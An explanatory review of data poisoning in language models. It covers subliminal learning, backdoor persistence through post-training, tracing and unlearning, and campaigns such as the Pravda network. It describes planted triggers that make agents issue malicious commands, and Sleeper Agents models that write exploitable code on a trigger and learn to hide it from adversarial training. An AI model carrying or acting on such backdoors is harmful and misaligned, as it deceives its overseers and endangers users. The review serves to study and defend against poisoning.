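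This gives the direction of the student's change but not its size, and it holds only for small changes. It also assumes that the teacher's weights changed, but in many experiments the teacher only received an instruction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains those cases by treating the instruction as a fixed direction added to the network's internal activity, which the student learns to reproduce. The researchers extracted such directions from Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. The directions helped a model predict number sequences most reliably when the sequences came from the same model. They also worked between two variants of OLMo 3, as expected if related models share most of the relevant structure.

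### Transfer between different models

Capabilities, as well as preferences, can pass from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the researchers trained a Qwen3.6 model to count letters and then had it answer general instructions. A student from the same original model trained on those answers, and its letter-counting accuracy rose by 16.8 percentage points. In a version that trained only part of each network, accuracy rose by 32.5 points, to 59.8%. But when the student was Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano, it scored 9.5%, compared with 9.8% before training and 9.3% for a control student.

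Tang and colleagues looked more closely at what the teacher and student models have to share. They used small research models, including 160-million-weight versions of Pythia that differ in their starting weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. They gave the teachers animal preferences and counted how many students assigned their teacher's preferred animal a higher probability than every control student did.

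| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

All of these effects were statistically significant, so the effect does not require shared starting weights, but it was far weaker without them. Changing only the order of the pretraining data also removed much of the effect. Knowing a model's original random weights would therefore not be enough to predict its response after a different pretraining run. In the Pythia models, the strongest transfer between different models often needed such long training that the student became worse at predicting ordinary text.

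Transfer was more consistent when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from its finished text. With this technique, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Developers use it to train small models from large ones, but someone who publishes web pages can't, because the pages contain only the chosen tokens.

Researchers disagree about which features of the number sequences carry the preference. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones of the same frequencies. This kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. In earlier experiments on larger models, shuffling the numbers had removed most of the effect. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), paraphrasing the text also destroys the signal. If so, a developer who rewrites web pages before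 training would probably remove it unknowingly.

### The student's training settings

Even with the right starting weights, subliminal learning depends on how the student trains. Many experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The rank of the addition limits how complex it can be. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights, so they called it an artefact of LoRA.

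Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, traced the pattern across ranks to using one learning rate for every rank. When they chose the best learning rate for each, the effect was strongest at the lowest rank. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, students named cats 87% of the time at rank 1 and 3% of the time when all their weights could change. With 500,000 sequences, even such students acquired the preference strongly. At the higher ranks, 40 passes through 10,000 sequences were less effective than two passes through 25,800 different ones.

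These results show that transfer can occur without LoRA, but they are weaker evidence of what typically happens, because Feng and colleagues selected the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer. An outsider couldn't choose a developer's learning rate.

A planted preference can also depend on the student's system prompt, the instructions placed before each conversation. In one experiment, Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student with its default system prompt. It later named wolves 50.4% of the time with that prompt and 12.9% without it, compared with a baseline of 8.9%. The preference could therefore seem absent in one product and appear in another that uses the same model with a different system prompt.

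### Preferences hidden in ordinary prose

Preferences seem to transfer more easily between model families through ordinary prose than through numbers. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher model that favours, for example, the United Kingdom answers everyday instructions. Filters then remove every answer that mentions the country or seems to favour it, but student models from other families can still acquire the preference. Feng and colleagues report that later investigations found faint traces of the preference in the remaining text, which people and language models could often identify.

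Another method, logit-linear selection, uses existing text instead of newly written text. It searches a dataset of accepted and rejected replies for pairs in which an instruction to love owls makes the accepted reply more probable relative to the rejected one. Training on these pairs can pass on the preference for owls, and Tang and colleagues note that this has also worked across model families. The method suits someone who can filter a developer's preference data, but not someone who can only add pages to the web.

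## How long the effect lasts and how it can be removed

Most of the experiments on optimised text tested a model soon after it had trained on that text. An author who wants a lasting advantage needs the effect to survive the rest of pretraining and the post-training that turns the model into a product. The author may also want the effect to reappear in the next model, which the developer trains on a new crawl of the web.

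### One passage, seen once

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured how long a model keeps what it learns from a single short passage. They trained 32 GPT-2 models, each with 124 million weights, from scratch on 2.5 billion tokens, over 9,536 steps with 256 excerpts per batch. At step 200, they replaced one excerpt for 24 of the models with a text containing a 194-token passage. Eight of these models saw the true story of a drummer who briefly stood in for Ringo Starr in the Beatles, eight saw an invented story about a pianist who played with the band, and eight saw random characters. The remaining eight models trained on the original excerpt.

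Each of these eight unaltered models was matched with three altered ones. All four started from the same random weights and, apart from the passage, trained on the same data in the same order. Speck and Shepard checked that the four models' weights were identical just before the passage was introduced, so any later difference must have come from the passage. Influence functions are meant to predict this difference without a second training run.

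The altered excerpt differed from the twin's in more than the passage, so the researchers compared the two groups of story models with each other. Fifty steps after the exposure, models trained on the invented story had a loss on it 0.039 lower than models trained on the true one. For the true story, the corresponding difference was 0.044. Both differences had the same sign in all eight comparisons. A drop of 0.04 in the average loss makes each token about 4% more probable on average, so a single exposure had a small but clear effect, which was about as large for the false story as for the true one.

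By the end of training, the difference for the invented story was 0.010, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Their test would probably have detected a difference of 0.025, so much of the original effect had probably gone. The result for the true story is less informative, because the test could reliably detect only differences of 0.079 or more, nearly twice the original effect. Speck and Shepard had not planned these comparisons in advance, and they tested only one story of each kind. They inserted the passage about 2% of the way through training, which left plenty of time for the model to forget it.

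The weights, however, never returned to where they would have been. At the end of training, the distance between an altered model and its twin was 44% of the distance between two models with different random starting weights. Random characters moved the weights about as far as the stories did. A small early change slightly alters every later gradient step, and the differences add up without preserving what the passage said. A large change in the weights is therefore not evidence that a planted claim has lasted.

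### Why repetition matters

When a claim appears on many pages, the model trains on it again before the effect of the last appearance has disappeared. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that developed TrackStar, observed this in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed the pretraining of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights and added passages about fictional subjects. Some passages appeared once, some ten times at intervals of 100 steps, and some ten times in different words.

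Each exposure immediately raised the log-probability of the facts in the passage. The gain then shrank until the next exposure, which added to whatever remained. The remaining share fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so if a quarter of the initial gain disappeared between the 10th and 100th steps, about another quarter would disappear between the 100th and 1,000th. Souly and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a backdoored model on clean text.

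A simplified calculation shows why the interval between exposures matters so much. Suppose each exposure raises a claim's log-probability by 0.04, and a fixed share r of the earlier gain remains at the next exposure. After many exposures, the total gain approaches 0.04/(1 − r).

| Share of the gain left at the next exposure | Total gain in log-probability | Effect on the claim's probability |
|---|---|---|
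| None | 0.04 | 4% higher |
| 50% | 0.08 | 8% higher |
| 90% | 0.4 | 49% higher |
| 99% | 4 | 55 times higher |

The comparison explains how the same page can have almost no lasting effect alone and a large one as part of a steady supply, although real forgetting doesn't remove a fixed share each time. Chang and colleagues extrapolated their curves to estimate how long a gain takes to disappear completely. They suggest that a model never learns a fact whose appearances are further apart than that, however long it trains. If they are right, a longer training run won't help an author whose pages are spread too thinly through a huge corpus.

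Exact copies raised the log-probability more than paraphrases did at first, but their effect faded faster, and after 2,000 steps the gains were similar. Forgetting was slower with large batches and with the low learning rates that developers use late in pretraining.

The repetition also has to continue for the effect to last. In six training runs, *Hubble* inserted texts only during one half or one quarter of pretraining, repeating some up to 256 times. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised them. A model given all the copies in the last quarter memorised more than one that had trained on them throughout. An outsider can't choose when its pages are used, but if the developer shuffles the corpus, about a quarter of them will fall in the last quarter of training.

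### Backdoors after post-training

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that a backdoor can survive safety training. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and exploitable code when it gave another. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning did not reliably remove the backdoor. Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour, did not reliably remove it either, and in some cases only taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. But the researchers had trained the backdoor into the models directly, which someone who publishes web pages can't do.

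Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned pretraining text could have a similar effect. They trained Qwen3 models with 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens. In the main experiments, they poisoned 0.1% of the tokens, using about 500,000 short documents. They then turned the models into software agents through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data. The backdoor made the agent issue a malicious command after a trigger, either a rare string or a kind of ordinary text that might occur in a user's request.

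The largest model reached a success rate of 92.7% with the ordinary trigger, but a prompt counted as a success if any of the agent's 32 attempts at it contained the command. Counting every attempt separately gives much lower rates.

| Model and trigger | Prompts with a success in 32 attempts | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights, ordinary text | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion weights, ordinary text | 51.9% | 10.9% |
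| 4 billion weights, ordinary text | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| 4 billion weights, rare string | 10.5% | 1.8% |

If every attempt has the same probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>32</sup>.

This reaches 93% when p is only 8%. A backdoor that works one time in twelve could therefore score 92.7%, and so could one that works about half the time, as this one does. With p at 50.9%, the formula gives almost 100% rather than 92.7%, so the real success rate must have varied between prompts, and the command must have been very rare on some of them.

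Hu and colleagues defend their way of counting by arguing that a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable for a malicious command, but someone selling kettles would gain much less from a recommendation that appeared in only one of 32 replies.

At a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the backdoor still worked on 1.4% of prompts, but in only about 22 of 32,000 attempts. It never worked on the same prompts without the trigger. This was a single training run with the rare string, so the fair comparison is with the matching run at 0.1%, which succeeded on 20.0% of prompts. Another run, with 50,000 documents, succeeded on fewer prompts (0.8%) than the run with 2,500, which the researchers attribute to chance. With 250 documents, the command did not appear after post-training in any of five runs.

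Post-training made the main backdoor more visible. Right after pretraining, the three largest models with the ordinary trigger issued the command on between 1.3% and 85.0% of prompts, again counting any success in 32 attempts. After supervised fine-tuning the average was 92.0%, and it hardly changed in the two later stages. Hu and colleagues explain that the models had not yet learned the conversation format when pretraining ended. A developer who tested for backdoors only at that point could have missed this one. The way the poisoned documents were written also mattered, and a different version with the same trigger and budget produced the command on only 3.2% of prompts.

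*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) tested backdoors planted in models that a developer would then adapt into software-engineering agents. Clean supervised fine-tuning weakened the backdoors, but reinforcement learning generally preserved what was left and sometimes strengthened it. In a model with 30 billion weights, the backdoor's success rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. In a 7-billion-weight model, a backdoor designed to persist still worked 76% of the time after both stages, compared with 20% for an ordinary one. Reinforcement learning may do little to remove backdoors because it rewards or penalises only the outputs that the model produces in training. If the trigger never comes up, the rewards don't directly discourage the planted behaviour.

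The evidence on contested answers is mixed, since the preferences planted by Zhang and colleagues survived post-training better than those planted by Graf and colleagues. Many developers add a stage of training on carefully chosen text between pretraining and post-training, as the Olmo 3 researchers did. Hu and colleagues say it is unknown how well poison survives that stage.

### Whether the effect reaches the next model

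Training a new model from scratch doesn't reuse the old weights, so a planted answer can return only through the training data. This happens most simply when the same page enters the corpus again. The author can leave the page online, and archives such as Common Crawl keep copies even after a page disappears. The new model would then learn the claim again, in competition with everything people have written since.

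Text written by the old model could also pass the planted answer to a new model, because people publish such text and developers sometimes train on it deliberately. In the idealised corpus, 10,000 documents give answer A and 250 give the planted answer, B. A model that always picks the most probable answer would never write B, so adding 1,000 of its answers to the next corpus would reduce B's share from 2.4% to 2.2%. But if B had already overtaken A, with 6,000 documents against 4,000, all 1,000 answers would repeat B, and its share would rise from 60% to 64%. Recycled text from such a model should therefore favour whichever answer is already more common. A model that draws its answers in proportion to their probabilities would leave the shares roughly unchanged.

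*Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) reports that, in experiments, existing poisoning and backdoor attacks do not spread easily from one model to another trained on its text. This is mainly because the questions developers use to generate the text have little in common with the poisoned data, so the first model rarely shows the planted behaviour. An attack designed to spread through such text worked about as well in the second model as in the first.

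Research on distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher's outputs, has produced similar results. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) found that most earlier backdoors did not pass from teacher to student, but they designed one that did in four model families. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), backdoored teachers gave a fixed refusal after one of four types of trigger, including the type De Muri and colleagues had designed. None of the students reproduced the refusal word for word, and even in the best case they were far less likely to do so than the teachers. The students could still have picked up a weaker tendency to refuse, which a test for exact matches might miss.

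These experiments also give the attacker more control than an outsider has. In *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026), for instance, the attacker builds and distributes the teacher. The attacker in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) is weaker, controlling only some of the contractors who write the teacher's fine-tuning data, but still has better access than someone who can only publish web pages. In subliminal learning, preferences can pass from teacher to student through unrelated text, but the effect is strongest when both come from the same original model. There is little evidence that planted web text would carry over from one generation of models to the next.

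### Tracing an effect to its source

To remove a planted answer at its source, a developer has to find the text responsible. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Influence*, report that ordinary influence scores often fail at this, and they developed a method that starts from a single wrong output. (They are not the Li and colleagues who tested influence functions on fine-tuned language models.)

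The method works on image classifiers. It first scores how much each training image influenced the wrong prediction. It then gives the test image a random label, alters the image by blurring or rotating it, for example, and calculates the scores again. For each training image, the program computes

change = influence after the alteration − influence before it.

The influence of a poisoned image drops sharply, because it supported one particular wrong answer. The influence of a clean image usually changes much less. Some clean images also show a large drop by chance, so the program tries several alterations and flags only the images whose influence drops nearly every time. If a clean image has a 30% chance of a large drop with each alteration, and the alterations are independent, the chance of ten large drops in a row is 0.3<sup>10</sup>, or about six in a million.

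Li and colleagues tested three kinds of attack, including the gradient matching of *Witches' Brew*. In some tests, they poisoned only 125 of 50,000 training images. They report that their method led to more successful removal than five other detection methods in every setting. They did not test it on language models. The method also needs at least one output that the developer knows to be wrong. A classifier that labels a stop sign as a speed limit has made an obvious error, but a recommendation for a particular kettle may not look like an error.

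A score based on one output can also favour training text that merely resembles that output in wording or format. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single output with a concept, represented by a direction in the model's internal activity, which a probe trained on that activity can supply. The developer can then ask which text pushed the model towards the concept, rather than which text made one reply more probable.

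Kowal and colleagues tested the method on real post-training datasets and on models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow task. It performed about as well as ordinary influence functions. Simpler versions based on probes did too, and were more than ten times faster, which matters a lot when a developer has billions of documents to search. But the developer would still have to know which concept to look for, and the tests did not involve planted web pages.

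### Retraining and unlearning

A developer with a complete list of the planted documents can remove the effect most reliably by retraining the model without them. Retraining a large model is so expensive that many developers would probably wait and leave the documents out of the next model's training data.

An incomplete list of the poisoned documents can be nearly useless for removing a backdoor. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Goel and colleagues in which retraining without a random half of the poisoned data failed to remove a simple backdoor, while retraining without any of it succeeded. A backdoor needs a nearly constant number of documents, which would explain this result. If 250 are enough and an attacker has planted 1,000, a developer who finds and removes 700 leaves 300, which is still enough. Partial removal should work better against a contested answer, where each document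 makes a small difference. In the example of 250 planted documents competing with 10,000 others, removing half of the 250 would cut the planted answer's probability from 2.4% to 1.2%.

Unlearning methods try to remove the effect from the finished weights without retraining from scratch. Some take gradient steps that raise the loss on the unwanted examples. Others delete or weaken the weights that matter most to those examples. They can't simply reverse the original gradient steps, because all the later steps built on them. In the runs by Speck and Shepard with the invented story, the distance between the altered and unaltered weights was about 170 times greater at the end of training than 50 steps after the exposure.

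Tests on image classifiers have given very uneven results. Li and colleagues found that both types of method could remove poison when the list of suspected images was reasonably accurate, but damaged the classifier's general accuracy when the list included many clean images. Such mistakes affected retraining much less. They also cite work by Pawelczyk and colleagues on the *Witches' Brew* attack, in which existing unlearning algorithms failed even with a complete list of the poisoned images. *MUBox* (2025) likewise reports that success varies greatly with the attack and the setting. One method preserved a classifier's accuracy when unlearning 2,500 mislabelled images, but not when unlearning 5,000.

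Unlearning may work better than retraining when the developer has found only some of the poisoned examples. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, point out that retraining then fails because the model learns the trigger again from the undiscovered examples. An unlearning method can use the known examples to locate and weaken the behaviour. Their method removed poison more effectively than an earlier method, SSD, and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

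A developer who knows exactly what the planted behaviour is may not need to find the documents. Souly and colleagues greatly weakened their language-switching backdoor by fine-tuning on examples of the correct behaviour. For a contested answer, a developer could similarly fine-tune on correct answers to many wordings of the same question. This might work quite well, since tests by Churina and colleagues suggested that false text can override a fact without erasing it.

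The order of training could offer some protection against poisoned text that the developer never discovers. *Hubble* recommends placing private or copyrighted text early in pretraining, so that the model is more likely to forget it. A developer could similarly train on anonymous web pages first and save text from trusted publishers for last. The *Hubble* experiments measured memorisation, not resistance to poisoning, so this defence still needs a direct test. It would also make the final, trusted portion of the corpus a more valuable target, because a page planted there would be most likely to have a lasting effect.

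## Attempts outside the laboratory

Researchers who poison a training corpus can train a matching model without the poison and compare the two. An outsider can't do this with a commercial chatbot, so the evidence about real campaigns is indirect. Most of it shows either that a text reached a public web archive or that a chatbot with web search repeated it, and neither is evidence that the text changed a model's weights.

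### Volunteers who edit Wikipedia

The most detailed claim of an effect on weights concerns the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a loose coalition of volunteers who add sourced passages about animal welfare to articles on restaurant chains, supermarkets and politicians. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, studied 125 of the group's edits to 115 articles and concluded that the edits have already shaped how leading models handle animal welfare. The researchers disclose that they belong to animal welfare organisations, and Gnauck is a member of the volunteer group. Unlike the false claims in most poisoning experiments, the edits are factual and follow Wikipedia's rules. They have a good chance of reaching a training corpus because nearly every major public corpus includes Wikipedia.

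The first test used TrackStar, which ranks texts by how closely their training gradients match a question's gradient. The researchers took 36 passages on animal welfare from 31 of the articles and paired each with a passage from the same article on another subject, such as the company's history. They scored the 72 passages on Llama 3.1 8B, using 80 questions about animal welfare and 90 other questions about the same companies and people, such as how many stores a supermarket has. A random ranking would, on average, have welfare passages in half of the top places.

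| Highest-scoring passages | Welfare passages among them, welfare questions | Welfare passages among them, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 68.0% | 51.7% |
| Top 10 | 66.6% | 49.4% |
| Top 15 | 63.7% | 48.3% |

The difference is clear, but TrackStar can score any text, whether or not the model trained on it. The paper doesn't compare the dates of the edits with Llama's training data cutoff, so some or all of the edits may have come too late to affect the model. The result shows that training on a passage about animal welfare would push the weights in a similar direction to training on a question about animal welfare, which is probably true of most passages on the subject, whoever wrote them.

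The second test used MAGIC, which differentiates through a whole training run. Brazilek and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, on 118 passages from the edits and 118 random passages from Wikipedia, then estimated how removing each passage would change the model's loss on the questions. MAGIC's estimates apply to only one training order, so they repeated the test with five random orders. For the welfare questions, the ten most influential passages all came from the volunteers in every order. For the other questions, four to six of the top ten came from the volunteers. The passages that most often ranked highly had specific, dated details, such as a restaurant group's promise to stop using eggs from caged hens. Brief statements of a politician's views usually ranked low.

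Each passage had a small effect. On average, removing one of the volunteers' passages would raise the loss on welfare questions by 0.003 to 0.004 more than removing a random passage. If the loss is averaged over tokens, this would make each token about 0.3% to 0.4% less probable. On the other questions, the difference was at most 0.0006.

The researchers checked the estimates by leaving out five subsets of passages in each run, and MAGIC ranked the effects correctly in all ten runs. The paper gives a p-value below 10<sup>−23</sup> for each run, which is far too small, because five subsets can be ranked in only 120 ways and a random guess has a 1 in 120 chance of being right. Ten correct rankings are still very unlikely to be luck, so MAGIC seems to have predicted this fine-tuning run well. But the volunteers wrote half of the training passages, and the other half had nothing to do with animal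 welfare. The researchers acknowledge that they would need welfare passages by other people to find out whether the volunteers' wording mattered.

In the third test, they fine-tuned one copy of the small model on the welfare passages and another on the random ones. On welfare text, the first copy had a perplexity of 8.4, 32% lower than the second copy's 12.4. The original model had 11.9. According to the paper's abstract, the test text was held out from training, but according to its methods section, they tested each model on the same two sets of passages used for training. If the methods section is right, the first copy may simply have memorised parts of the welfare passages. The copy trained on random passages improved by a similar proportion on those passages, from 15.5 to 11.4.

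None of these tests measured what a chatbot writes or what happens in pretraining. Brazilek and colleagues argue that the effect would be only two to five times weaker in a leading model, partly because developers repeat Wikipedia several times in training. They compare the 15 trillion tokens used to pretrain a leading model with about 1 trillion for the small one. But they measured the effect in fine-tuning, where the volunteers' passages made up half the data. If each of the 118 passages had 1,000 tokens and appeared nine times in pretraining, they would account for about 0.000007% of 15 trillion tokens. The researchers also note that news reports and press releases repeat many of the same facts. This would help a model learn the facts, but it would also make it harder to tell whether the Wikipedia edits were responsible.

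A direct test would be to pretrain two small models on corpora that differ only in whether the Wikipedia articles include the edits. A test needing less compute would be to take open models from before and after the edits and compare how much their answers changed for the edited companies and for similar companies that the volunteers had left alone.

### The Pravda network and web search

The Pravda network is a much larger campaign, with about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, described it in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The network published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, suspected that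 the articles were meant for AI systems rather than people and called the tactic "LLM grooming". Its researchers were more cautious about motive in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, writing of a "potential intent".

NewsGuard tested chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, using three prompts for each, one of them designed to elicit misinformation. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues then ran a smaller academic study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), submitting 13 prompts repeatedly from Britain and Switzerland. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard used 30 questions about newer claims spread by Russia, China and Iran.

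| Test | Chatbots | Answers | Web search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, early 2025 | 10 | 450 | Eight cited sources; unclear for the other two | 34% repeated the false claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 | 416 | Yes | 5% supported the false claim |
| NPR, July 2026 | 6 | 180 | Yes | About 75% debunked the false claim |

The percentages aren't comparable because the tests used different claims, prompts and scoring rules. None of them distinguished between answers that came from search and answers that came from the weights.

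Some of the answers in the NewsGuard audit must have come from search. One chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, about two weeks before NewsGuard published its results, which is too short to train and release a model. But about 151 of the 450 answers repeated a false claim, and only 56 linked to Pravda articles containing false claims, so at least 95 of the 151 had no such link. For these, the chatbots may have found the same story on other sites, accepted the false premise of a leading question, or drawn on their weights.

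Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of the Pravda citations to data voids, which are topics with so little reliable coverage that a search mainly finds poor sources. In their study, all 34 answers that cited Pravda sites were responses to narrow questions about details missing from mainstream coverage. No answers cited Pravda sites when the question was about a broad claim that reputable outlets had already debunked. Only four of the 34 answers used the Pravda pages to support a false claim.

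This convincingly explains why the search tools found Pravda pages, but it doesn't rule out an effect on the weights. The researchers expected successful grooming to produce Pravda citations in response to all kinds of prompts. But planted text should also have its largest effect on the weights where little other text contradicts it, so a poisoned model might well fail on the same narrow questions. The researchers also couldn't fully rule out that the chatbots had made up some of the false answers themselves, and 13 prompts cover only a few topics.

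Later audits also point to search. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda pages directly in March 2025 and began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that false answers in NewsGuard's general news audits rose from 18% to 35% in a year. Chatbots had added web search by then, but they had also stopped declining to answer, so search may explain only part of the increase. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a rate of more than 28% among 11 chatbots, using claims that were not specific to Pravda.

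The claims in the NPR test first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so many of them were probably too recent to be in the weights. The chatbots challenged false claims more often than ordinary search results did. Anthropic's Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a claim than when it succeeded, which also suggests that the failures came partly from search.

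### State propaganda in training data

To test the weights directly, researchers need a model that can't search. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, used Llama 3.1 405B Base. The researchers gave the model the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it continued with the rest. It reproduced one 2023 article almost word for word. The article, by the Russian state broadcaster RT, was about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year.

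They couldn't run this test on the Pravda network, because the model's training data end in December 2023 and the network published most of its articles later. They found that Common Crawl held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. If these pages passed filters as often as the unfiltered web pages that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested, about 3,500 would get through FineWeb's pipeline but only 80 through DCLM's. The real numbers could be higher, since many pages in that test failed only because they weren't in English.

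A model won't necessarily learn a text that is in the archive. Common Crawl had stored nearly 10,000 pages from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but the researchers couldn't get the model to reproduce any of its text. Common Crawl stored most pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, without their text, because a browser had to run a script to load it.

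DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data. The model's ability to continue the RT article shows that a piece of propaganda entered a large model's weights. But a model that can continue an article from its first sentence won't necessarily repeat its claims when asked about the subject, and the researchers didn't test whether this one did. DFRLab also states that only full retraining can remove such content, but in several poisoning experiments ordinary fine-tuning greatly weakened what researchers had planted.

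States may have more influence in languages where they control much of the available text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies 118 million state media articles in 114 languages, and finds that state media supply up to 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. That is 178 times the 0.1% poisoning rate used in many experiments, although it doesn't measure any effect on models' answers. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders in Chinese than in English. The researchers found a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom. This is probably the best real-world sign that published propaganda can affect weights, but the difference between languages could have other causes. A government that controls the media also removes critical text, which leaves less to contradict its propaganda.

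*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers removed the Pravda network's domains and other sites under EU sanctions from its training data. Blocking the network's domains won't exclude all of its material, because it keeps adding new domains and republishes stories that also appear elsewhere. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that the fact-checking company CheckFirst found links to Pravda sites in some Wikipedia articles.

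### Poisoning as protest

Other people publish bad text to make AI models work less well. Poison Fountain, which produces fluent text with deliberate errors, launched in January 2026. According to Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026), its organisers ask website owners to add links that lead crawlers to this text, and say they want to draw attention to the vulnerability of AI models. Futurism describes a more aggressive aim, to sabotage the models, and cites a report that the project's members work for major US AI companies. By August, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* was describing a growing online movement that hopes to make future models too unreliable to use.

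No published measurement appears to show that these efforts have damaged a model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues traced 564 documents of this kind in Common Crawl. If each were 1,000 tokens long and all of them passed the filters, they would make up about 0.00001% of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's. Developers' own crawlers may have collected more. But general damage is also hard to achieve, because errors on many unrelated subjects don't reinforce one another as errors that follow one rule do.

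### Marketing and text written by models

Companies have a motive to influence chatbots' recommendations, but the documented cases mostly involve search, as the hot-dog hoax did. The clearest evidence of commercial text in a model's weights comes from the press releases that DFRLab tested. Glassbridge sites also carry announcements paid for by advertisers, which Common Crawl can collect without running a script. Given a company's name, Llama 3.1 405B Base reliably supplied the phone number and web address from its announcement. It also reproduced most of a press release for a Chinese state broadcaster's documentary about the Iraq War. Press releases often appear on many sites, so the model may have trained on copies from elsewhere. There is no sign that the advertisers were trying to reach a training corpus. Making a model prefer one company's kettle to another's would be much harder than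 getting it to repeat an obscure company's phone number, because nobody else publishes a competing number.

Propagandists use language models to write articles, and NPR reports that this has increased the output of at least one pro-Kremlin site. In such cases, people choose the message and use the model to write the text. No reliable public report describes a model that published text on its own initiative to influence later models, or a company that planted marketing text for training and then measured a change in a commercial model's weights.
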